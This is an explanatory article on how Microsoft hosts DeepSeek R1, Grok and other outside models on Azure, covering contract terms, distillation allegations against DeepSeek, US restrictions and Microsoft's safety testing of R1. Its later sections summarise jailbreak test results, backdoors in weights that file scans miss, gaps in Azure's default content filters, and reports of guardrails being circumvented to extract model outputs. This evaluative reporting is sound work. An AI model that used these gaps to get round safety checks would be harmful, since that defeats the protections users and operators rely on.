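# Microsoft's hosting of DeepSeek R1, Grok and other third-party models on Azure

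## What it means for Microsoft to host another company's model

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rents out computing power and sells access to AI models, most of which other companies built. In January 2025 it added R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while Microsoft was reportedly investigating whether people linked to DeepSeek had extracted outputs from OpenAI's models. In May 2025 it added Grok 3 from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Microsoft has since rated Grok models less safe than others it sells.

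DeepSeek and xAI both compete with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which Microsoft is a major shareholder. DeepSeek drew wide attention early in 2025 because its chatbot cost a fraction of what rivals had spent and showed the reasoning behind its answers, according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App*. xAI, which has used the name SpaceXAI in 2026, is best known for the Grok chatbot on Musk's social network X. When Grok 3 came to Azure, GeekWire noted that Musk was publicly at odds with OpenAI, "Microsoft's biggest AI partner", and had added Microsoft as a defendant in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

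A trained language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called its weights. The host is whoever loads that file onto powerful chips and runs the calculation that turns a prompt into text, and it need not be the developer. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it without using DeepSeek's servers. xAI had not released Grok 3 that way, so Microsoft needed xAI's cooperation to host it. Microsoft's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) presented the launch as a collaboration.

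### One request on Azure

A company building a tool to summarise customer complaints might choose R1 for the job. Its programmer would find R1 in the model catalog of Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building applications on AI models that was called Azure AI Foundry until late 2025. The catalog held over 1,800 models when R1 joined. According to Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available in the model catalog*, the programmer clicks "deploy" and gets a web address and an access key in less than a minute. The tool then sends each complaint to that address.

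When an Azure customer asks DeepSeek R1 to summarize a complaint, the complaint goes to servers that Microsoft manages. A filter screens it for harmful content unless the customer has turned the filter off, and the model then sends back a summary. In its data terms for this class of model, Microsoft promises that the developer cannot see prompts or outputs or use them to improve its own products. The hosted model does not connect to any service DeepSeek operates, so DeepSeek receives neither the complaint nor the summary.

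Microsoft's abuse monitoring, however, searches for patterns of misuse and may select a sample of prompts and answers for review, first by other AI models and then, where necessary, by authorised employees. Where requests are processed depends on the type of deployment the customer chooses. A "Global" deployment lets Microsoft process them in any region where it runs the model, while a "DataZone" deployment keeps processing within an area such as the United States or the European Union. For Grok 3, the DataZone deployment cost 10% more: $3.30 instead of $3 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one), and $16.50 instead of $15 per million tokens of output.

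Microsoft meters those tokens and puts them on the customer's Azure bill. It is less clear which terms apply. In its catalog documentation, Microsoft states that it sells such models under its standard contract, the Product Terms, with Microsoft support and service guarantees. Further down, it states that these purchases "aren't subject to Azure service terms" and that the licence supplied with the model governs its use. It also classes all outside providers' models as "Non-Microsoft Products", a label it elsewhere applies only to models it does not sell directly.

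Customers can be fairly sure who handles their data and who bills them, but much less sure who is accountable if the model writes a bad summary. In the version of *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* in effect in October 2024, before R1 arrived, Microsoft left it to each model's licence to define the developer's accountability for the model and its outputs. Whichever model they use, customers are still responsible for obeying the law, reading the model card (which describes the model's uses and limits), choosing a suitable model and adding safeguards.

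### Four arrangements

R1 in this example is a "Direct from Azure" model, one of a selected group that Microsoft sells, hosts and supports. Other models reach Microsoft's customers by other routes, and the route determines whose servers run the model and whose promises cover it.

| Arrangement | Example | Who runs the model | Whose terms cover the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed in the catalog | Open models from Hugging Face | The customer, on rented Azure machines | Microsoft's, for the machines |
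| Direct from Azure | R1, Grok 3 | Microsoft | Microsoft's |
| Run by the developer on its own terms | Grok 4.1 Fast in Copilot Studio | xAI | xAI's |
| Developer as Microsoft's subprocessor | Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | xAI | Microsoft's |

Microsoft merely lists most of the models in its catalog, which has grown past 1,900. Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public library of open models, maintains hundreds of the entries. To use one, a customer rents virtual machines by the core-hour, loads the weights onto them, and goes to Hugging Face's forum when something breaks. Content filtering happens only if the customer builds it in. According to Microsoft's documentation, the providers "typically" validate these models themselves.

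In an intermediate arrangement, a partner's model is sold by the token. Microsoft runs the servers and processes the prompts, while the developer sets the price and licence, and customers are charged through Azure Marketplace. A programmer would notice little difference from using R1, but Microsoft is not the seller, and the developer provides support.

Microsoft runs and sells the models in its Direct from Azure group, including R1 and Grok 3, and stands behind the service. It says it has evaluated these models and reviewed them against its internal Responsible AI standards, so including a model in the group is a kind of endorsement, while merely listing one in the catalog is not. In a post from around the time of the Grok 3 launch, Microsoft said the group included models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, and announced that it would add Grok 3, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick,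 and Mistral's Codestral 2501.

Customers got Grok 4.1 Fast on quite different terms. In February 2026 Microsoft added it to Copilot Studio, which companies use to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for them. Microsoft told customers in *More choice, more flexibility* that xAI's models run outside Microsoft-managed environments and that their relationship with xAI would be "independent of Microsoft". Business customers accordingly contract with X.AI LLC under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026). The model was off by default and available only to users in the United States. An administrator had to opt in, and the people building agents also had to accept xAI's terms, according to Microsoft's Copilot Studio documentation. Microsoft still vouched for the model to some extent, saying that every model in Copilot Studio passes security, safety and quality evaluations before rollout.

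A subprocessor is an outside company that handles customer data for Microsoft under Microsoft's contract with the customer. Microsoft requires subprocessors to pass a security and privacy assessment, then monitors them, and forbids them to use the data for anything except the service it hired them to provide. Microsoft gives customers advance notice of new subprocessors, though PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* reports that the notice period is now shorter for AI subprocessors.

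Since September 2026, members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, have been able to test Grok on these terms in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint* (Shintaku, 2026), a post on a blog headed "Microsoft California", stresses that Microsoft's usual data commitments apply here and describes the older Copilot Studio arrangement as "use at your own risk". Grok is again off by default. Windows Central's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot* adds that it is unavailable in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association countries and the United Kingdom during testing, and that it works under Microsoft's system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. These prompts should make Grok less irreverent than it is on X.

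Anthropic's Claude falls into different parts of this scheme depending on the Microsoft product. In the Foundry catalog, Anthropic's own terms govern the data, and according to a reply on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, the processing runs on outside infrastructure managed by the model provider. That puts Claude in the same category as Grok 4.1 Fast, despite its catalog listing. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into the Office programs, Claude was also first offered under Anthropic's terms. Microsoft then made Anthropic a subprocessor, effective 7 January 2026, and turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers outside Europe. On 1 May, it shut off the old option of using Claude under Anthropic's terms in Copilot.

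Microsoft has long run OpenAI's models on Azure, and since July 2026 OpenAI has also run them for Copilot as a subprocessor. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) offered GPT-5.6 both ways and gave administrators about two weeks to object before the OpenAI-run version switched on automatically. Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile*, pointed out that Copilot requests may now go to OpenAI's infrastructure as a result. Whether Microsoft "hosts" GPT-5.6 therefore depends on the product and on an administrator's setting.

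Customers do not always notice which arrangement they are in. According to an AI-generated answer posted in January 2026 on Microsoft Q&A (2026), Foundry presents Microsoft's and third parties' models "in a unified manner", which can confuse people about billing.

### Why Microsoft wants a wide catalog

Microsoft has been fairly open about its motives. When it added R1, it said its aim was "bringing the best AI models together in one place". When it added Grok 3, it said it supported an open, diverse AI ecosystem "rather than relying on a single model provider". It did not name the provider, which was presumably OpenAI. Before R1 reached Azure, Reuters had reported that Microsoft was working to bring its own and third-party models into 365 Copilot. ITPro's *OpenAI continues to be our partner on frontier models* attributes that work to performance and cost, and reports Microsoft's assurance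 that OpenAI remained its partner for the most advanced models. By August 2026, Microsoft was declaring that the "era of the single best model is over" in the opening line of a post about new Foundry models.

Azure earns money when customers run models on it, and which model they run matters less. Customers can reserve a fixed amount of processing capacity in advance and move it freely among the Direct from Azure models, including OpenAI's, DeepSeek's and Grok. A customer who loses faith in one developer can switch to another without leaving Microsoft. Having several suppliers also gives some protection against outages, a benefit Windows Central mentions for Grok in Copilot.

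The commercial case for hosting other companies' models doesn't require Microsoft to sell any particular one. Its catalog of 1,900 entries would have been just as broad without R1. But the commercial case does explain why Microsoft moved quickly when R1, a cheap model, suddenly became famous, and why it gave xAI a place at its annual conference while xAI's owner was suing Microsoft.

### The banned app and the model on sale

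On 8 May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified before the US Senate's commerce committee at a hearing whose title began "Winning the AI Race" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Senator Jacky Rosen asked how the country should treat AI models from adversaries such as China. Smith answered that Microsoft does not let its employees use the DeepSeek app. According to Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper, he cited the risks of "data going back to China" and of answers containing what people would associate with Chinese propaganda. Microsoft did not carry the app in its app store either. By then, Azure had been selling DeepSeek's model for more than three months.

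Smith argued in defence that the app and the model are different things. According to Tiber Creek Group (2025), he told Rosen that because the model is open source, developers can analyse the code and remove harmful side effects. Microsoft had made the same distinction in February. In a post about its security products, Microsoft (2025) explained how to protect applications built on R1, but warned that DeepSeek's consumer app ran on DeepSeek's own servers, where data practices might not meet a company's requirements. Microsoft offered tools to identify employees using such apps.

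The defence answers the worry about data. An app combines a model with servers, storage and a privacy policy. Bereziuk notes in *Microsoft employees banned from using Chinese chatbot DeepSeek* that, under DeepSeek's policy, user data is stored on Chinese servers, subject to laws that oblige companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence services. The model's weights are numbers in a file and cannot send data anywhere by themselves, so when Microsoft runs them on Azure, the prompts go to Microsoft. Customers still have to trust Microsoft's account of how it handles those prompts, as they do with everything else on Azure.

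Hosting DeepSeek's model on Azure does not remove any propaganda it picked up in training, because that slant is in the weights. The same weights will produce the same evasive answer about Chinese politics on a server in Virginia as on one in China. DeepSeek may well add filters or instructions in its app that do not come with the download, and Microsoft's copy would be free of those. Smith's remark about analysing the code, as Tiber Creek Group reports it, is not quite right, because nobody can find a political bias by reading billions of numbers the way a programmer finds a suspicious line in a program. Open weights do allow testing and further training, which can reduce a bias if somebody checks the result. Smith did say that Microsoft had altered the model.

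The distinction also requires that someone other than the developer host the model. Users of Grok 4.1 Fast in Copilot Studio sent their prompts to a model hosted outside Microsoft's environments, much as users of DeepSeek's app send theirs to DeepSeek. Their protections were xAI's contract and a setting that administrators controlled.

By June 2026 Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for one of its own products. Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026) reported that the company was testing a DeepSeek model for Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks across the Office programs. The model would be optional and would run entirely on Azure, which addresses concerns about where the data goes. Microsoft also told Axios that it had trained the model further and added safeguards, partly to reduce bias, which hosting alone had evidently not addressed.

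## DeepSeek R1: hosting a model suspected of copying OpenAI's outputs

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, a sell-off wiped almost $1 trillion off technology stocks tied to AI, including Microsoft's. On 28 January, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained output from OpenAI's technology without authorisation. On 29 January, Microsoft added R1 to its Azure catalog.

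The one-day gap between Bloomberg's report and the launch is striking but not very informative, because Microsoft's own security researchers had raised the suspicion the previous autumn, before R1 was public.

### What Microsoft's researchers saw

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) cites people who asked not to be named because the matter was confidential. They said that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw individuals take a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, the paid interface that lets outside software send prompts to OpenAI's models. The researchers believed these individuals might be linked to DeepSeek. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor, reported the activity to OpenAI.

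The group was only believed to be linked to DeepSeek, and the sources said only that its activity could break OpenAI's terms of service or could mean that it was getting around limits on how much data it could obtain. Bloomberg did not report them as saying that the data had gone into R1. That claim came from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models but did not describe it. OpenAI was more careful, saying it was reviewing "indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". Microsoft declined to comment. DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund where it started, did not immediately respond.

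### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains similar abilities. For example, a developer that wants its model to get better at mathematics can send 100,000 problems to a stronger model, the teacher, and save the answers. It then adjusts the weights of its own model, the student, until the student tends to produce the teacher's answers to the same problems. With enough varied examples, the student also improves on problems outside the set. It learns much more from answers that show their working than from bare results, which is why the accusations against DeepSeek centre on OpenAI's "reasoning outputs".

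The teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts at problems, and training then favours whatever earned high grades. According to Just Security, DeepSeek in effect used Anthropic's Claude this way.

Distillation doesn't require access to the teacher model's weights. Someone who stole GPT-4's weights could run GPT-4 the same day, while a distiller has only the model's outputs and still needs a capable model of its own and the computing power to train it. OpenAI's terms give customers the rights to the outputs they pay for but forbid them to use those outputs to build competing models, so the alleged wrong is closer to a breach of contract than to unauthorized access.

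DeepSeek also distils openly, and published several smaller models that it trained with R1 as the teacher. It needed nobody's permission because it owned R1. OpenAI's complaint is about the same technique being used on its models without its consent. Microsoft promised in its launch announcement that customers would be able to run R1's "distilled flavors" on Copilot+ PCs, a line of Windows computers.

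### The evidence since January 2025

DeepSeek partly denies copying OpenAI's outputs. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1*, which they revised in January 2026, that they built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. They say this text came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. They concede that some of those web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly.

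That denial covers pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Anyone who had collected worked answers from OpenAI would more likely use them in the later stages, which teach a model to reason and converse. DeepSeek started those stages for R1 with thousands of example conversations.

The best evidence that R1 did not need OpenAI's reasoning is a related model, R1-Zero, which was trained without the examples. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program scored each answer for correctness and format. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1 scored 79.8%. Going by these figures, the stages in which copied answers could have entered most directly added little to R1's mathematical ability,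 though they made it much more helpful in general. But V3-Base had already been trained on OpenAI's answers from the web before any of this began, and copying could still have happened even if it was unnecessary.

OpenAI has made its case mainly to Congress. In its April 2025 report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. CyberScoop reports that US industry leaders told the committee of evidence that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts. OpenAI told the committee that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees getting around its models' guardrails to extract reasoning. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek had used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training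 data. Because the committee relied partly on OpenAI, its conclusion adds only limited independent support for OpenAI's claim.

In a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. These claims are more specific than those of January 2025, but they come from a competitor's internal review, and the memo mainly concerned the training of R1's successors.

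The US government then made the allegation itself in NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation (2026), which stated as fact that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1. The advisory listed a dozen American models that DeepSeek had distilled to train R1 and V3.

That list includes Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out after January 2025 and so cannot have contributed to the original R1, which Microsoft put on Azure that month. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough. The agencies may also have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later in 2025. For DeepSeek, the advisory names the models and the skills taken from them, such as legal work and writing, but does not include the account records or traffic that led the agencies to their conclusion.

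Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published an outcome of their joint investigation. Tech Policy Press noted in 2025 that experts disagreed about how DeepSeek had trained R1. Later evidence makes it likely that people at DeepSeek extracted outputs from OpenAI's models in breach of the company's terms. How much of the original R1 came from those outputs is still unknown, and it could be very little.

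### Should Microsoft have waited?

The case against Microsoft is that it had grounds to suspect DeepSeek of breaking OpenAI's terms, that selling R1 rewards the suspected breach, and that Microsoft should therefore have held R1 back until it knew more.

Microsoft had grounds for suspicion, since its own staff supplied them. The lack of a proven breach would be a good defense in a lawsuit, but it is a weak argument against delaying the launch. Azure had no obligation to carry R1, and a company can put off a launch for a few weeks on evidence that falls well short of proof.

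It is less clear that selling R1 rewarded DeepSeek, because the model's MIT licence lets anyone run or sell it without paying DeepSeek. But Azure gave DeepSeek credibility, which is very useful to a Chinese start-up that wants Western business customers. Nine days after R1's release, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had it in the catalog of a platform it described as "trusted, scalable, and enterprise-ready".

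Microsoft's gain from hosting R1 is clearer. If R1 did acquire abilities from OpenAI's models, Microsoft was earning money from something taken from its partner. That seems a stronger objection than that hosting R1 rewarded DeepSeek, though Microsoft, as a large shareholder in OpenAI, also bore part of any loss.

R1's weights were already public, which weakens the argument that Microsoft should have waited to host it. A delay would not have kept the model from anyone, so it would have done very little for OpenAI. Customers could still have run the weights on rented Azure machines, without Microsoft's default content filter. "Somebody else would have sold it" is generally a poor excuse, since it would cover nearly anything, but it is relevant to how much good a delay would have done.

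If Microsoft had promised to wait for the investigation's outcome, it still could not sell R1, because none has been published almost two years later. It would have been more reasonable to expect Microsoft to pause for a few weeks and then publish what it had found out about the model's origin. Microsoft did neither, and its launch announcement did not mention the suspicion.

Another reply is that OpenAI is itself accused of training its models on other people's work without permission. Gizmodo wrote that there was "no violin small enough" for it. The apparent hypocrisy weakens OpenAI's claim to sympathy, but both companies can be in the wrong. The accusation does more to explain Microsoft's position. Microsoft already sold OpenAI's models while people disputed how OpenAI had obtained its training data, so refusing every model with a contested origin would have meant dropping its most important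 supplier. The cases differ, though not obviously in OpenAI's favour. DeepSeek allegedly breached terms that its employees would have accepted when they opened accounts, whereas most of the writers whose work OpenAI collected had no agreement with it.

### Would proof have changed the answer?

Proof that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's outputs in breach of its terms would probably not change Microsoft's legal position much. OpenAI's natural claim would be against whoever held the accounts, and Microsoft had not broken those terms by running a model that DeepSeek had published. Proof that DeepSeek had stolen weights would matter more, because R1 might then contain OpenAI's property, but none of the accusers has alleged that.

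In September 2026, the three agencies announced that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs it had extracted. Microsoft was unlikely to get a much firmer finding without a court case. It went on selling DeepSeek's models, and by December its DeepSeek range on Azure included V4 Flash 0731. The same catalog offered GPT, Claude and Grok models, three of the four families that the agencies said DeepSeek had distilled. Whatever Microsoft thinks of the finding, it evidently does not treat copying by a developer as a reason to drop that developer's models.

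Microsoft opposes distillation in other settings. It helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body created in 2023 that has since worked against unauthorised distillation. Yet Axios reported that Microsoft was also testing DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork. A company can try to stop extraction through APIs and use open weights that already exist without contradicting itself. But extraction is worthwhile only if the resulting model finds users, and Microsoft can bring it many. The agencies' recommendations do not address this problem. They asked American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, degrade the answers those accounts receive, and share intelligence with cloud platforms, but did not say what cloud platforms should do about the finished models.

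### What Washington has restricted

The US government has acted against DeepSeek mostly by restricting what its own agencies buy and use. In an order dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October, the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the order at length. The order does not apply to the agencies' national security systems. A December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek's use in intelligence systems of that kind.

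The order probably applies to DeepSeek models on Azure when the customer is one of these agencies. Besides DeepSeek's own products, it covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That seems to include a tool that an agency or its supplier builds on Azure's copy of a DeepSeek model, as well as a version of Copilot that uses a DeepSeek model. The wording is less clear about direct access to the model through Azure's endpoint, where Microsoft only runs DeepSeek's weights, though it would be strange to ban the tool and allow the model it uses.

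The department's reasons apply less well to Azure than the wording of its order does. It was worried mainly about prompts reaching servers in China and about flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and Microsoft's hosting avoids both. It also warned that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which would be a concern wherever the weights were hosted. It did not cite the agencies' advisory on distillation, so the order is not based on the suspicion that DeepSeek copied anyone.

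An agency that wanted to keep using DeepSeek through Azure had 60 days from the order's issuance to ask CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, for an exception. It had to show a compelling need and describe other ways to reduce the risk. If the 60 days began on 24 July, the deadline passed about four weeks before the public could read the order.

The order does not require Microsoft to remove DeepSeek from its catalog, and other customers can keep using it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the order does not affect private computers or personal use, and that agencies will struggle to track third-party products built on DeepSeek. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, promoted a wider ban, the No Adversarial AI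 Act, which had not passed at the time and would keep all AI models from foreign adversaries off federal systems.

On 20 November the same committee and the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all of which use such models but are not cloud companies that sell access to them. The committees found that businesses adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price.

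The report has no legal force. Its 12 recommendations include a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026). As Smalley describes it, the bar depends on where a model was developed, so it would apply to an electricity company using DeepSeek for a sensitive task even if the model ran entirely on Microsoft's servers in the United States. Microsoft would lose some customers for DeepSeek's models but could keep selling them to everyone else.

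Much of the two chairmen's argument was about dependence. They compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace, and warned that models are harder to trace because anyone can download one, rename it and build it into another product. That is a fair worry about open weights, but it applies less to hosting, because a model used through Azure leaves a deployment record and a monthly bill, so it is easier to find and replace than a downloaded copy.

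## What Microsoft's safety evaluation of R1 consisted of

When Microsoft began offering R1 on Azure in January 2025, it told customers that the model had been through "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", which it said covered automated tests of how R1 behaves and a thorough check of its security. It did not name any tests, give scores or say what result would have kept R1 out of the catalog. Two weeks later Microsoft repeated the claim, adding only that its other models had gone through the same process.

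Microsoft's claim that R1 underwent a safety evaluation would be true even if the model had done badly. The claim also covers very different kinds of work. Checking a file for malicious code doesn't show whether the model would help someone make a weapon, and putting a filter around a model doesn't change the model itself.

### Nine days

DeepSeek had released R1 only nine days before Microsoft listed it. Warren (2025) reports in The Verge article *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, moved "with haste" to get engineers to test and deploy the model. Warren calls this an unusually quick turnaround for Azure.

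Nine days is plenty of time for automated testing. Singer, Karbasi and colleagues at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreak test on R1 at about the same time for less than $50. Microsoft later spent much longer on Grok 4, which Warren reports it red teamed throughout July 2025, though by then Microsoft had special reasons to be cautious about Grok. Nine days would also have been very little time to retrain a model of R1's size and test the result.

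### What the tests could have found

Model files can contain program code as well as weights, and an attacker can make that code run when someone loads the model. File scanners check for such code, much as antivirus software does. Dang, of the security company HiddenLayer, describes the scanner that checks open models for malware and known vulnerabilities before they join Microsoft's curated collection. Such a scan is a good way to address the Department of Homeland Security's concern that DeepSeek's models might contain malware.

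Scanning is much less effective against a backdoor in the weights, a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only under certain conditions, such as when the prompt contains a particular phrase. A backdoor of this kind contains no malicious code to find. HiddenLayer's scanner is meant to detect backdoors too, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats them as a separate and subtler problem than malicious code. Microsoft was still publishing research on the problem a year after R1's launch, so it is doubtful that any scan in January 2025 could have ruled out a backdoor.

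Automated harm tests measure a model's behaviour by giving it a fixed list of harmful requests and using a classifier to judge whether each reply is harmful. A widely used list, HarmBench, has 400 items on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons. The result is the percentage of replies judged harmful, which makes models easy to compare but covers only the harms on the list and the way the tester asked about them.

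A model that grades answers in a safety test can also make mistakes. Microsoft offers customers a tool in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o generates attacks and another grades the answers. Microsoft compared the grader's ratings with people's on 500 short English texts for each type of harm. The ratings agreed well on sexual content and self-harm but less well on violence and hate, partly because they were based on different guidelines. Microsoft has not said whether it used this tool on R1 before the launch.

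In red teaming, people traditionally attack a system as an adversary would and change their approach when an attack fails. They can find problems that nobody had thought to list. How much they find depends on their skill and the time they have, and a system may still have problems even if they find none.

It isn't clear how much of R1's red teaming was done by people. *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (Foley, 2025) quotes Microsoft officials as describing "automated red teaming, content safety integration, and security scanning", which suggests that software did much of it. But VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* summarises a March 2025 Microsoft post that mentions extra red teaming for R1, so people may well have been involved too.

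Microsoft described its evaluation of R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek released in May 2025, in more modest terms. *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2025), Microsoft's announcement, said that the model had undergone "Azure's safety evaluations", including "assessments of model behavior and automated security reviews". It did not repeat the words "rigorous" and "red teaming". Microsoft may have tested the update less, or it may only have changed the wording.

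The announcement also warned customers that researchers had found R1-0528 scoring lower than other models on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, "though in line with DeepSeek-R1", as Moneypenny put it. Microsoft thus acknowledged that the original R1 had scored poorly too, which it had not told customers in January.

### The filter around the model

The protection Azure customers had from the first day was Azure AI Content Safety. It is a set of classifiers, which are separate models that sort text into categories, and it does not change R1's weights.

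The classifiers check each prompt for hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. "Low" includes stereotyping and mild fictional violence, while "medium" includes intimidating or demeaning language aimed at a particular group. By default, the filter blocks text graded medium or high, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. If the prompt passes, the classifiers also grade R1's answer. Microsoft also lists a default check for jailbreaks in prompts and checks for copied text and code in answers.

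A customer can use a toggle to turn the filter off for a given deployment, either at the start or later. A customer can also end up without it by accident because, according to the same documentation, a programmer who reaches the model through an interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API gets no filtering unless they set it up separately.

Suppose a user of the complaint-summarising tool asks R1 to write a message threatening to beat up a named shop assistant. The classifiers should grade the request as violence of at least medium severity and block it before it reaches R1. If the user asks about Taiwan and R1 politely gives Beijing's official position, the answer goes through because none of the four categories applies. If R1 writes a login page with a security flaw that lets attackers read the customer database, that would go through too, because the default code check only looks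 for copied code.

Microsoft notes in its benchmark documentation that the default filters "don't target categories in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical security", which are among the most dangerous subjects. A request in those areas may still trigger the violence classifier if it mentions hurting people, but a purely technical question might not.

### The version Microsoft changed

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a stronger claim at the Senate hearing in May 2025. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, he said that Microsoft itself had been able to "change the code in the model" in order "to remove the harmful side effects".

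Smith did not say which version of R1 he meant. His description fits MAI-DS-R1, a retrained R1 that Microsoft lists separately in its catalog. Microsoft started training it in March 2025, so it cannot be the R1 that customers had been using since January. Microsoft's cards for DeepSeek's own models don't mention the changes he described. A customer who picked DeepSeek R1 from the catalog almost certainly got the weights as DeepSeek published them, though a senator listening to Smith could easily have concluded that Microsoft had changed that model.

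According to the *MAI-DS-R1* model card, Microsoft took about 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public dataset, and added about 350,000 of its own, in many languages, on topics where people had reported bias in R1. It had R1 write out reasoning and an answer for each question, then trained R1 further on the results. Microsoft doesn't explain how it got frank answers from a model that tended to avoid these topics. It may have prompted R1 differently or thrown away the evasive replies.

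It then compared the two models on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about topics R1 tended to block, and on 320 prompts from HarmBench.

| Measure | Original R1 | MAI-DS-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked topics: share of prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.3% |
| Blocked topics: how well answers fit the question (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| HarmBench: harmful answers overall | 44.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful answers on chemical and biological prompts | 35.7% | 14.3% |
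| Harmful answers on cybercrime prompts | 51.9% | 38.5% |
| Harmful answers on copyright prompts | 75.0% | 26.3% |
| AIME 2024 mathematics problems solved | 73.3% | 73.3% |

The retraining was very effective at reducing censorship and did not weaken the model's mathematics. It was less effective at reducing harmful output. MAI-DS-R1 still gave harmful answers to about a fifth of the HarmBench prompts, and to well over a third of those about cybercrime, so "remove" overstates what Microsoft did. Microsoft notes on the model card that earlier limitations remain, "including security considerations".

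The table also includes a safety score from Microsoft for the original R1, which was missing in January. Microsoft found that R1 gave harmful answers to 44.1% of the prompts overall and failed on more than a third of the chemical and biological ones. Copyright failures raise the overall figure, and many customers will care less about a model that recites song lyrics than about one that helps with a chemical weapon. Microsoft published these results as a baseline for its own model, not as the result of its pre-launch evaluation, so what its engineers had measured by 29 January is still unknown.

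### What outside testers found

According to Fortune (2025), Singer and colleagues published their test on 31 January 2025, two days after Microsoft listed R1. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, used software to search for a jailbreak for each, and found one every time.

SecurityWeek reports that the same method succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% of the time against the other models. R1 did worst, but the gap between it and the next-worst result was four percentage points, or two of the 50 prompts.

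The 100% is compatible with Microsoft's 44.1%, although both come from HarmBench. Singer and colleagues tried to get past R1's refusals, while Microsoft describes no attacks in its comparison and probably gave the model the requests directly. Together, the results suggest that R1 refused slightly more than half of harmful requests when asked directly, and hardly any when attacked.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a much larger evaluation in September 2025. It tested R1, R1-0528 and a later model, V3.1, against four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

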